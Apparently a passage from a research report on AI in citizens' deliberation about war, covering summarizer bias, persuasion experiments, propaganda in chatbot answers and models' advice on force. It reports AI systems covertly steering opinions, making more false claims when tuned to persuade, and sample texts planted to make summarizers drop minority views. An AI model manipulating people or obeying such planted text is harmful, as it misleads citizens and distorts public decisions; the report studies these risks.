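Summaries also represented speakers of less-used languages less faithfully. The gap was clearest in the Claude models, and it remained when the researchers gave the models the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that those translations may already have lost something. The measurement may also account for part of the gap, because it compares an English reconstruction with a speech in a language such as Estonian, and the software for such comparisons is weaker in less-used languages. The sample also contained few speeches in these languages. Speaking order had a larger effect than language in every model.

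The Claude summaries also included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. The bias was in what they omitted, as they showed no similar pattern of misrepresenting the other parties. Phi-4's summaries had the same tilt, but only when it summarized in stages. Without stages, it left out so many speakers that no difference between parties was measurable. Fixing one fault in a summarizer can therefore reveal another, so anyone who makes a fix should rerun all the other tests. In a debate about rearmament, extra space for one side's arguments could make that side look better prepared than it was.

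### A coverage ratio for 1,000 submissions

A simple way for officials to check a summary is to calculate a coverage ratio for each view:

coverage ratio = the view's share of the summary ÷ its share of the input

A ratio of 1 means the view got space in proportion to its support. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this test and counts a summary as unfair if any group's ratio is below 0.8.

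Suppose a government asks for views on conscription and receives 1,000 submissions, 150 of them from conscientious objectors. Their share of the input is 15%. If the summary is 400 words long, the ratio depends on how many of those words convey the objectors' views:

| Words for the objectors | Share of the summary | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 1.0 |
| 48 | 12% | 0.8 |
| 24 | 6% | 0.4 |

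Whoever runs the test has to decide how to measure the input. Zhang and colleagues count words. If the objectors wrote 400 words each and everyone else wrote 200, the objectors would have supplied 26% of the words, and a 60-word passage would have a ratio of only 0.58. Counting people seems fairer for a public consultation, because otherwise a campaign could gain space in the summary by writing at length. Organisers would still have to decide how to treat 100 copies of the same letter.

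Proportional space also works poorly for very small groups. If five of the 1,000 submissions came from army doctors, a proportional summary would give their views two words.

### What the ratio misses

A view can get its full share of words and still come out weakened. Suppose many of the objectors wrote that they would go to prison before they killed anyone, and that they would also refuse a desk job that freed another person to fight. Here are two ways to summarize them, each 23 words long:

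- "Some would go to prison before they killed for the state, and would refuse any desk job that freed someone else to fight."
- "Some raised concerns about how military service might affect people with strong personal beliefs, and hoped the government would consider offering flexible roles."

Both have the same coverage ratio. But a minister who read the second could offer the objectors desk jobs and believe the problem solved.

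A summary can also keep a position and drop the reasons. Consult, a tool the British government built for analysing consultations, identifies topics and then rewords any that imply agreement or disagreement. *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), calls the result a "neutral topic framework". This makes sense for counting, and the tool records agreement with the proposal separately. But under a neutral heading such as "exemptions on grounds of conscience", one count could combine people who want exemptions with people who think them unfair, so officials would need to see each topic split by side.

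Recent models are much better at identifying which side a comment takes than at agreeing on its reasons. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 91% to 96% of the time. But when each model named the main argument in its own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments. Some of the disagreement was about wording, but even when the models chose from a fixed list of 17 categories, all four agreed on just 30%. With that list, GPT-5.4 matched the human choice of category 63% of the time and Gemini 70%.

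Many comments make several points, so two models can each pick a different point without being wrong, but the choice determines what a minister sees. One model might file an objector's letter under "religion" and another under "cost of prisons", and both would correctly count the writer as opposed.

### What officials do without AI

Officials also leave out views when they summarize submissions, and unlike an AI summarizer, they don't always process every one. In Britain they usually read some of the responses, draw up a list of themes and then sort the responses by theme. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives 100 to 200 responses as the recommended first reading, and reports that officials sometimes analyse only a sample in large consultations. If ten of the 1,000 submissions on conscription made a particular argument, a random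 sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 11%.

The department and the Alan Turing Institute compared the themes their tool found with those identified by people who had not seen its results. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified (75%), with a range of 57% to 85% on individual questions. Only half of the tool's themes matched one on the human lists. Some of the rest may be themes people overlooked or thought too minor, and the tool may have invented others. The evaluation doesn't separate these, so we can't tell whether the people or the software missed more.

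The next task was sorting responses under agreed themes. The tool's choices generally matched people's about as well as people's choices matched one another's, or better. This is fairly good evidence that AI can match officials at sorting, at least on transport.

The evidence for Consult is weaker than it looks. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, evaluated it on a consultation about disability benefits in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Consult scored 0.816 against a human reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with, and two people who edit the same draft separately will tend to end up further from each other than from the draft. In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, Makinson and colleagues (2025) give a score of 0.76 for Consult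 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures.

In the disability evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so by their judgment Consult's errors were mostly omissions. The evaluators found that these errors barely changed the ranking of themes, but they left out every theme found in fewer than 5% of responses because the ranks of rare themes are unstable. Their finding therefore doesn't show how the errors would affect a view as rare as the army doctors'.

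Zhang and colleagues also applied their coverage test to summaries that people had written of reviews and other texts, and found that these often underrepresented some groups too. None of these comparisons involved a note-taker at a citizens' panel, who can ask a speaker what they meant.

### Repairs that researchers have tested

Telling the model to be fair does little. Cunningham and colleagues instructed it to give all speakers equal attention, which had no significant effect on the bias from speaking order. In the older tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding a definition of fairness to the instructions reduced the share of GPT-3.5's summaries that were unfair from 51% to 47%.

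Giving the model an intermediate task seems to help more. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), asking a model to first count how often each opinion occurs can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models, but works less consistently in small ones. For debates, the best evidence is for summarizing in stages, although this didn't remove the differences between languages or parties.

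The Department for Transport's tool goes through the responses several times, shuffling them so that none is always in the middle, and merges the results. The department found that this produced better lists of themes, but doesn't report how much it helped with rare ones. The tool also searches specifically for rare points that might matter to policy. In live use, it had already found 90% of the rare points on the final lists. The review method favoured the tool, because the reviewers started from its list and read only a sample of the responses themselves. A blind test of the rare points would be much more informative.

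Najera and colleagues propose using several models and having people read the comments the models disagree on. In a small trial with 40 comments, a human reader who saw the models' labels revised 21 of their own labels, and nine of those revisions introduced an idea that none of the models had initially suggested. This suggests that people can add ideas the models miss, but the trial had only one reader, so it doesn't show that the new labels were better.

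Newer models may need less help. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a human researcher agreed on 95.9% of decisions about which of seven themes appeared in students' comments. Those themes were prominent, though, and agreement can be high even when a model misses a rare theme entirely. If 3% of comments mention a theme and the model misses all of them, it can still agree with the human on 97% of decisions about that theme. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours wider use of AI but still describes preserving minority perspectives as "a non-trivial demand".

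People may also try to make a summarizer leave out their opponents' views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes sample texts written to do this. One cites impressive evidence for a policy and concludes that "the task of weighing outdated or minority opinions is no longer necessary". A campaign could put such a sentence in a submission on conscription, so organisers should add a few to the submissions in a trial run and check whether the objectors' share of the summary shrinks.

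For a consultation of this size, the most dependable fix may be to have the AI sort the submissions and a person read the minority's. If the 150 objectors wrote about 275 words each, the average in the British defence review, one official could read them all in under three hours. The models would misclassify some objectors, so the official should also read a random sample of the other 850 submissions.

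## Experiments on how far AI can shift political opinions

An AI that talks with citizens can change their opinions, not just misreport them as a summarizer might. To measure this effect, researchers usually instruct a chatbot to argue for one side and survey people before and after they talk to it. A mini-public would give its AI nearly the opposite instruction, so the experiments mainly show how much a government or company could sway a panel if it wanted to.

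### How large the shifts are, and how long they last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It had 76,977 participants, all UK adults, and used 19 language models, from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Some of the 707 issues concerned foreign policy and defence, but the main results pool all the issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated the policy again. In the average condition, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

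Elections are a harder test because many voters have already made up their minds. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a presidential candidate or party leader in three countries. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. About one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, said they had changed how they intended to vote (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

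The effect in the United States may have been smaller because people already had firm opinions of Donald Trump. If so, opinions on a new war involving a country few people know well could shift at least as much as opinions did in Canada and Poland.

Chatbots are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

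Most of this influence had faded when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, with the AI's effect down from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single conversation with a voter a year before an election, but much less so for a citizens' panel, which votes at the end of the weekend and may never meet again. A temporary shift would be enough to change the panel's recommendation on whether to bomb a missile site.

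### What makes a model persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

Hackenburg and Tappin's team varied how they built and instructed the models. The table compares the gains in persuasion with the changes in the accuracy of the models' claims.

| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in its original training | +1.6 points | Rose in models trained alike; varied widely in commercial ones |
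| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different later training | +3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | Fell by 10 to 16 points in the most persuasive models |
| Tailoring to the individual | +0.4 points | Not reported |

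The small effect of tailoring is surprising, since many people fear that AI will exploit what it knows about each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas in the British study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. Organisers of a mini-public can't assume that withholding participants' personal details from the AI will greatly limit its influence.

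The amount of information mattered far more. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Instructing the AI to supply facts worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values.

The fact-checking software, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. The average conversation contained about one false or misleading claim, but the conversations expected to be most persuasive contained six or seven, or 30% of the roughly 22 claims the models made in each. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

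The false claims were probably a by-product of the models supplying so many facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. This suggests that an AI could be both persuasive and accurate, but anyone who selects a model for persuasion alone is likely to get a less accurate one.

Participants were poor at spotting the errors. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

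In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, though most claims were accurate on average. According to a commentary on the study quoted by Nature Asia, such uneven errors can appear even when models are explicitly told to be truthful. A panel on rearmament might therefore hear one case that sounds honest but contains twice as many mistakes as the other.

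Making the AI write shorter, slower messages reduces its advantage over human debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A mini-public could easily adopt the same limit, and short answers would also give members time to check a claim or ask an expert about it. But even the slower AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, so the limit can't replace control over what the AI is told to do.

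AI companies' own safeguards seem unlikely to provide that control. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which chatbots from four leading companies agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

### Hidden slants and the value of warnings

An AI that helps people write can influence them less visibly than a chatbot that openly argues with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant configured to favour one answer. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

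Williams-Ceci and others have since studied biased assistants of this kind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that opinionated models have consistently changed people's minds on a range of social issues, and that users are often unaware of the influence. If organisers using the Habermas Machine also offered members an assistant to help write their opinions, any slant in the assistant could enter those supposedly independent opinions, and the drafting model would then faithfully represent that slant.

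Warnings can reduce the influence of chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that argued against their views, or in a randomly chosen direction if their views were near the middle. Some first read a short notice saying that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Without the notice, opinions moved by about 8 points. The notice cut this shift by 48% and had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. Adding to the notice which side the model would argue made no significant difference.

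That is a large benefit for a few sentences, and a panel should probably show them to every member. But about half the shift remained. The warning may also work less well against a writing assistant, because people are less likely to suspect words they have accepted as their own. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also makes people discount accurate and balanced answers, which would be a problem for a panel that relies on AI for information.

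### Persuasion about defence and foreign policy

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI can change people's minds about starting or ending a war. The closest, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), assigned 336 Americans in 2024 to discuss the US defence budget with one of three chatbots. One chatbot argued for an increase, one argued for a cut, and one was instructed to stay neutral. Participants gave their preferences on an eight-point scale before and after the discussion.

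The average preference on military spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured an increase, fell by 0.44 with the one that favoured a cut, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the first result differed significantly from the neutral chatbot's. The study is therefore evidence that a chatbot can increase support for military spending, but it does not show that the chatbot favouring a cut lowered support more than the neutral one did. About a third of the people recruited dropped out, some because of connection errors, which weakens the comparison.

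Wise and colleagues also report that chatbots sometimes pushed people the other way when the message clashed with their values, but their figures give this little support. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 moved towards higher spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, but so did 9 of 35 who talked to the neutral one. Liberals were no more likely to move towards cuts after hearing the case for an increase than after a neutral conversation. Organisers shouldn't count on citizens' values to protect them from a slanted AI.

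Another experiment covered four little-known political topics, including unilateralism, the idea that a country should act alone in foreign affairs (GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). Its 299 participants talked with versions of ChatGPT, some of which had hidden instructions to answer as a committed Democrat or Republican. People tended to move towards the model's bias, even when it went against their own party. According to Wise and colleagues' summary of the study, merely recognising the bias gave people little protection.

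To test whether people dismiss an AI from a hostile country, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) introduced the same chatbot to 403 Americans as either American or Chinese. Participants at first trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less, but its arguments were just as persuasive. Labeling a chatbot's country of origin may therefore do little against foreign influence, including in wartime. More hopefully, the finding also suggests that people can consider an argument on its merits even when they distrust its source.

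### The case for letting AI inform citizens

The best argument for using AI in deliberation is that it can correct false beliefs that people hold strongly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A model then responded to those reasons. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second, a newer model reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked with it about something unrelated. Of those who started out leaning towards belief, 23% ended up leaning towards disbelief.

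The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. These are some of the results from the first experiment:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the model tries to persuade with evidence | 10.9 points |
| The model only informs | 11.6 points |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| The model tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

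Evidence accounted for most of the effect. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the first three versions may not be exactly equal, but they clearly differed from the last one. People who hold a view that others regard as irrational can still respond to reasons.

An AI that responds to each person's reasons would be valuable before a war. At the Iraq poll in Philadelphia, an AI could have asked each participant who thought that some September 11 hijackers were Iraqi why they believed it, and answered them individually. One expert on a stage can't do that. Someone embarrassed to ask a basic question in front of the group might also ask an AI.

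A model can correct a belief only if it has access to the relevant evidence. The September 11 hijackers' nationalities were public, but the state of Iraq's weapons programmes was not, and a model trained on expert opinion in January 2003 would probably have told participants that Iraq had chemical weapons. Dialogue with AI can also lead people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as reject them, according to experiments cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Since listeners are poor at spotting false claims, they depend on whoever selects and checks the AI's evidence.

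The second row of the table shows that telling a model to inform and not persuade did not reduce its influence. That influence is desirable when it corrects a plainly false belief. But informed people disagree about whether to send troops, and a model told only to inform could still move a panel a long way by supplying more facts for one side. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that ordinary AI summaries of historical events can shift opinions without any instruction to persuade. An instruction to be neutral is worth giving, but organisers have to measure whether it worked.

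### From one listener to a group

In nearly all these experiments, one person talked with one chatbot, with nobody else there to object. Members of a mini-public can compare answers, challenge a claim and put it to experts who disagree with each other. This ought to considerably reduce a slanted AI's influence on subjects that someone in the room knows about. It would help less with claims the members can't check, such as one about an enemy's missiles.

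Other participants in a conversation can make people easier to persuade. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants shared a conversation with an AI persuader and a second AI agent that was also a target of the persuasion. They changed their attitudes more if the second agent gave in than if it held out. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed was an AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. A simple remedy is to keep AI agents from taking part as members.

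A moderator's influence is harder to remove. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes groups that divided money among charities. One version of an AI facilitator reduced the share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, which changed the real payout. AI facilitation did not significantly improve consensus, yet participants consistently preferred having it. If a panel on military aid behaved the same way, a survey of members' satisfaction would not reveal that the facilitator had changed the budget.

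Another system, an AI facilitator, had instructions to stay neutral on contested motions. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports that participants in both of its studies still moved towards the motions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. That equals about 4 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly half the shift that Orchinik and Rand's chatbots produced without a warning. The discussion itself may have caused the movement, so this isn't evidence that the facilitator was biased. To test for bias, organisers would need to compare these results with those of similar groups that discussed the same motions without the facilitator.

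An AI can also help before the group meets, without supplying any arguments. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, and then discussed a policy in groups of three. The 128 groups that had used the chatbot had moderately better discussions, with fuller reasons and more respect for counterarguments, than groups that had watched an unrelated video or answered similar questions in writing.

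The same language model asked the questions and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured the style it encouraged, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. People who used the chatbot changed their minds mainly while reflecting, and the others mainly during the group discussion. This could be honest reflection, but no other member could see what the AI had asked. A panel that used such a chatbot on a question of war should keep the private conversations, with members' consent, so that they can be checked.

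### Which findings count as manipulation

Manipulation, as defined earlier, bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of giving reasons. In the conspiracy experiments, the model mostly persuaded people by argument. It responded to the reasons people gave, they could reject its evidence, and most of the effect disappeared when it argued without evidence. Telling people that the model would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

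The slanted writing assistant is a clear case of manipulation. It put one side's words into people's writing without asking them to weigh any reasons, and it changed their beliefs. It would still be manipulation if the slant had come from the training data by accident, because the definition doesn't require intent.

The chatbot that argued for higher defence spending is harder to classify, because Wise and colleagues say that its facts were accurate, and participants could disagree with it. But it was instructed to steer people "subtly" and to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it, and participants didn't know that it was promoting one side. That makes it manipulation too, since people could not allow for a purpose that the chatbot concealed. Orchinik and Rand found that a warning about persuasion removed about half of their chatbots' effect, which suggests that concealment matters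 in practice. The defence chatbot would have been arguing rather than manipulating if it had introduced itself as an advocate for a larger military budget and then made the same points.

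## How models answer questions about war, and what neutrality would require

Most of the persuasion experiments used models that researchers had told to take a side. A model can also favour one side in a war without being told to, because of the text it learned from, the web pages it finds or the language of the question. Researchers have tested for this since 2023, mostly with questions about Ukraine and Gaza. To call an answer slanted, they had to decide what a fair answer would be, and people often disagree about that when the subject is war.

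### The same war in different languages

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of violent events. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died, repeating the question 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

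The model was also more likely to deny a strike, or describe a different event, in the attacker's language. It did this 50 times in Hebrew and seven times in Arabic. In Turkish, it often answered questions about Turkish airstrikes by describing how Kurdish militants had killed 13 Turkish citizens in a cave. When the researchers asked more generally about the Israeli strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

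GPT-3.5's death tolls were too high in both languages, so a citizens' panel that averaged them would still have overestimated the deaths. The tolls were well above those in Arabic news reports, which roughly matched the database. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model was confusing these strikes with deadlier and better-known ones.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and GPT-4, which showed the same pattern in a small rerun, is old too. The study is now useful mainly for its method. Any organiser can easily repeat the test by asking a model the same numerical question in two languages.

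In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) tested three chatbots that could search the web, using 28 questions based on Russian disinformation about Ukraine. They ran the test in three languages, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. The table shows the share of chatbot answers that matched the researchers' own.

| Chatbot | English, 2023 and 2024 | Ukrainian, 2023 and 2024 | Russian, 2023 and 2024 |
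|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61%, 96% | 64%, 89% | 4%, 82% |
| Google's Bard, then Gemini | 64%, 75% | 96%, 61% | 56%, 25% |
| Microsoft's Copilot | 46%, 64% | 64%, 54% | 46%, 57% |

Newer was not always better. When Google replaced Bard with Gemini, its answers improved in English and got much worse in the languages of the two countries at war. Some of the decline came from refusals, such as Gemini's failure to answer whether Vladimir Putin was responsible for Russian war crimes. (Perplexity's 4% was a language problem, since in 2023 it could barely write Russian.)

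The scores also depend on the researchers' answer key. They marked an answer wrong if it dated the war to 2022 without mentioning 2014, or if it called the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine a civil war. There are good grounds for both decisions, but they are interpretations of events, whereas whether Ukraine has nuclear weapons is a question of fact. A panel's organisers should score factual and interpretive questions separately, because people who disagree about the war could accept the factual score even if they reject the interpretive one.

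Chatbots could also contradict themselves. *Stochastic lies*, an audit that put each of the 28 questions to the same chatbots four times, reports that in some comparisons more than half the answers differed in accuracy from one attempt to the next. Consistency had improved by April 2025. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a later audit of four chatbots, reports inconsistency rates of 3% to 4% for three of them and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even 3% is a problem when 40 small groups ask the same question, because one group could get a different answer about who bombed a hospital. Organisers can avoid this by saving the first checked answer and giving it to every group.

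More recent tests suggest that Western chatbots now get most of the well-documented facts right. In January 2026 the research project Policy Genome published a test of six chatbots on seven Russian propaganda claims, including that Ukraine staged the massacre at Bucha. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reports that Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT were reliable on the whole. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek did mostly well in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers. With seven questions, 29% is presumably two answers, which is enough to show that the problem exists but too few to estimate how common it is.

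Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, did much worse. According to Policy Genome's founder, Samokhodskyi, its answer in Russian was that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing. When asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal.

However, a chatbot's country of origin doesn't always predict its answers. In July 2026, Russia Matters asked American, Russian and Ukrainian chatbots who was winning the war in Ukraine. The Russian chatbot Alice called the war a stalemate, while the Ukrainian chatbot Lapathoniia said Russia had the advantage.

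### Planted propaganda and ordinary state media

Governments might try to influence chatbots by publishing large amounts of propaganda for them to find or learn from. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers.

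*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. Its audit collected 416 answers to 13 questions about Kremlin claims, and only 5% of them supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 8% of answers and usually treated the claims with some caution. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting as disinformation some answers that had flagged a claim.

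Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to very specific questions that hardly any reputable outlet had covered. The audit calls such gaps "data voids". A chatbot that searches one may find only propaganda, whether or not anyone aimed it at AI. In the first days of a war, most of the interesting questions fall into data voids. The risk is greater for a panel on a war, whose members may well ask what a missile hit in a particular village two days ago, than for someone who asks who invaded Ukraine.

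Other tests found higher failure rates. In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested six chatbots, with NewsGuard's help, on 30 English questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than an ordinary page of search results to leave it entirely unchallenged, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots failed more than 28% of the time in January 2026 when tested on ten false claims in the news.

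The gap between 5% and 28% is probably due in large part to what each team asked and counted. NPR, for example, counted muddled answers as failures. When its testers asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not warn until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR seems right to count that answer as a failure, because a panel member who stopped reading after the second paragraph would have believed the story.

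The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports tests of four chatbots in five languages for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions about the war, 18% of answers to slanted ones, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that chatbots were still citing Russian propaganda.

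Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbots either block these sources or label them clearly. Labels seem better for a panel. Members discussing ceasefire terms need to know what Russia demands, and Russian officials are the best source for that, though a poor one for what happened at Bucha.

Propaganda can also enter a model during training, where no label will reveal it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the Pravda network and the Russian broadcaster RT in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. A major open model could reproduce some of the propaganda almost word for word. That proves the model had learned the text, but not that it would repeat the claims when asked an ordinary question.

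The evidence of influence is stronger for ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) found that about 1.6% of the Chinese documents in a large training collection matched state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then gave an open model extra training on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

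That experiment used Llama 2, an old model. But in a blind comparison of commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions, human raters judged the answer in Chinese more favourable than the one in English 75% of the time. The team has since repeated its audits on current models and found much the same pattern. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom, though this is only a correlation.

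These findings are more worrying for deliberation than the Pravda network, because a government can influence AI answers just by controlling its own press, without targeting AI. A fact-checker could also miss the effect, since an answer can describe a government's motives too kindly without containing a false statement.

For a panel on war, the simplest protection against bias is to have the AI answer only from documents that people on each side have checked, and say so when the documents don't contain an answer. This gives whoever selects the documents the power to slant the AI, but outsiders can read a list of documents much more easily than they can read training data.

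### How readily models recommend force

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests what models advise governments to do. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the AI company Scale AI wrote 400 short scenarios about international relations, a quarter of them on whether to escalate a dispute. Each scenario refers to "Actor A" and "Actor B". The researchers replaced these labels with many pairs of countries, which produced 66,473 questions for seven models from 2024.

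In one scenario, Actor A rejects a border treaty with Actor B because the disputed land contains valuable resources. The model must advise Actor A either to accept the border or to send in troops. Given two choices like these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, Russia or India. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most cautious.

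The most useful result here is that the name of the country changed the models' advice. This difference largely remained when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios common to all five countries. If a model recommends force to the United States more often than to Russia, that may reflect greater trust in American power, or simply more training text about American interventions.

Jensen and colleagues also summarise earlier crisis simulations in which models acted as governments. In some, the models escalated unpredictably and used nuclear weapons. In another wargame, AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. A further study found that small changes in wording could change a model's recommendation. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests newer models in simulated nuclear crises and credits them with sophisticated reasoning.

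These results are weak evidence about how a model would moderate a discussion among citizens. An adviser in a simulation has to recommend something, usually from a short list, and the options listed affect the choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was no force, but when Jensen and colleagues added the option of threatening force, it mostly chose that. A moderator decides whose turn it is and whether a remark is off topic, without recommending anything, and a model could do that fairly regardless of what it would recommend as an adviser.

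A model that always advises against war is not neutral either. Its caution might be useful in diplomacy, but when summarising a discussion it could shorten the arguments of members who want to fight. Organisers would learn more by giving a model transcripts of real discussions and checking how it treats each side.

### Can an AI be neutral about a war?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI can't be completely politically neutral. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, since a moderate position is still a position. Saying nothing tends to help the stronger side, including in international conflicts. People can't reliably verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Models also learn from text that people wrote and selected with their own biases.

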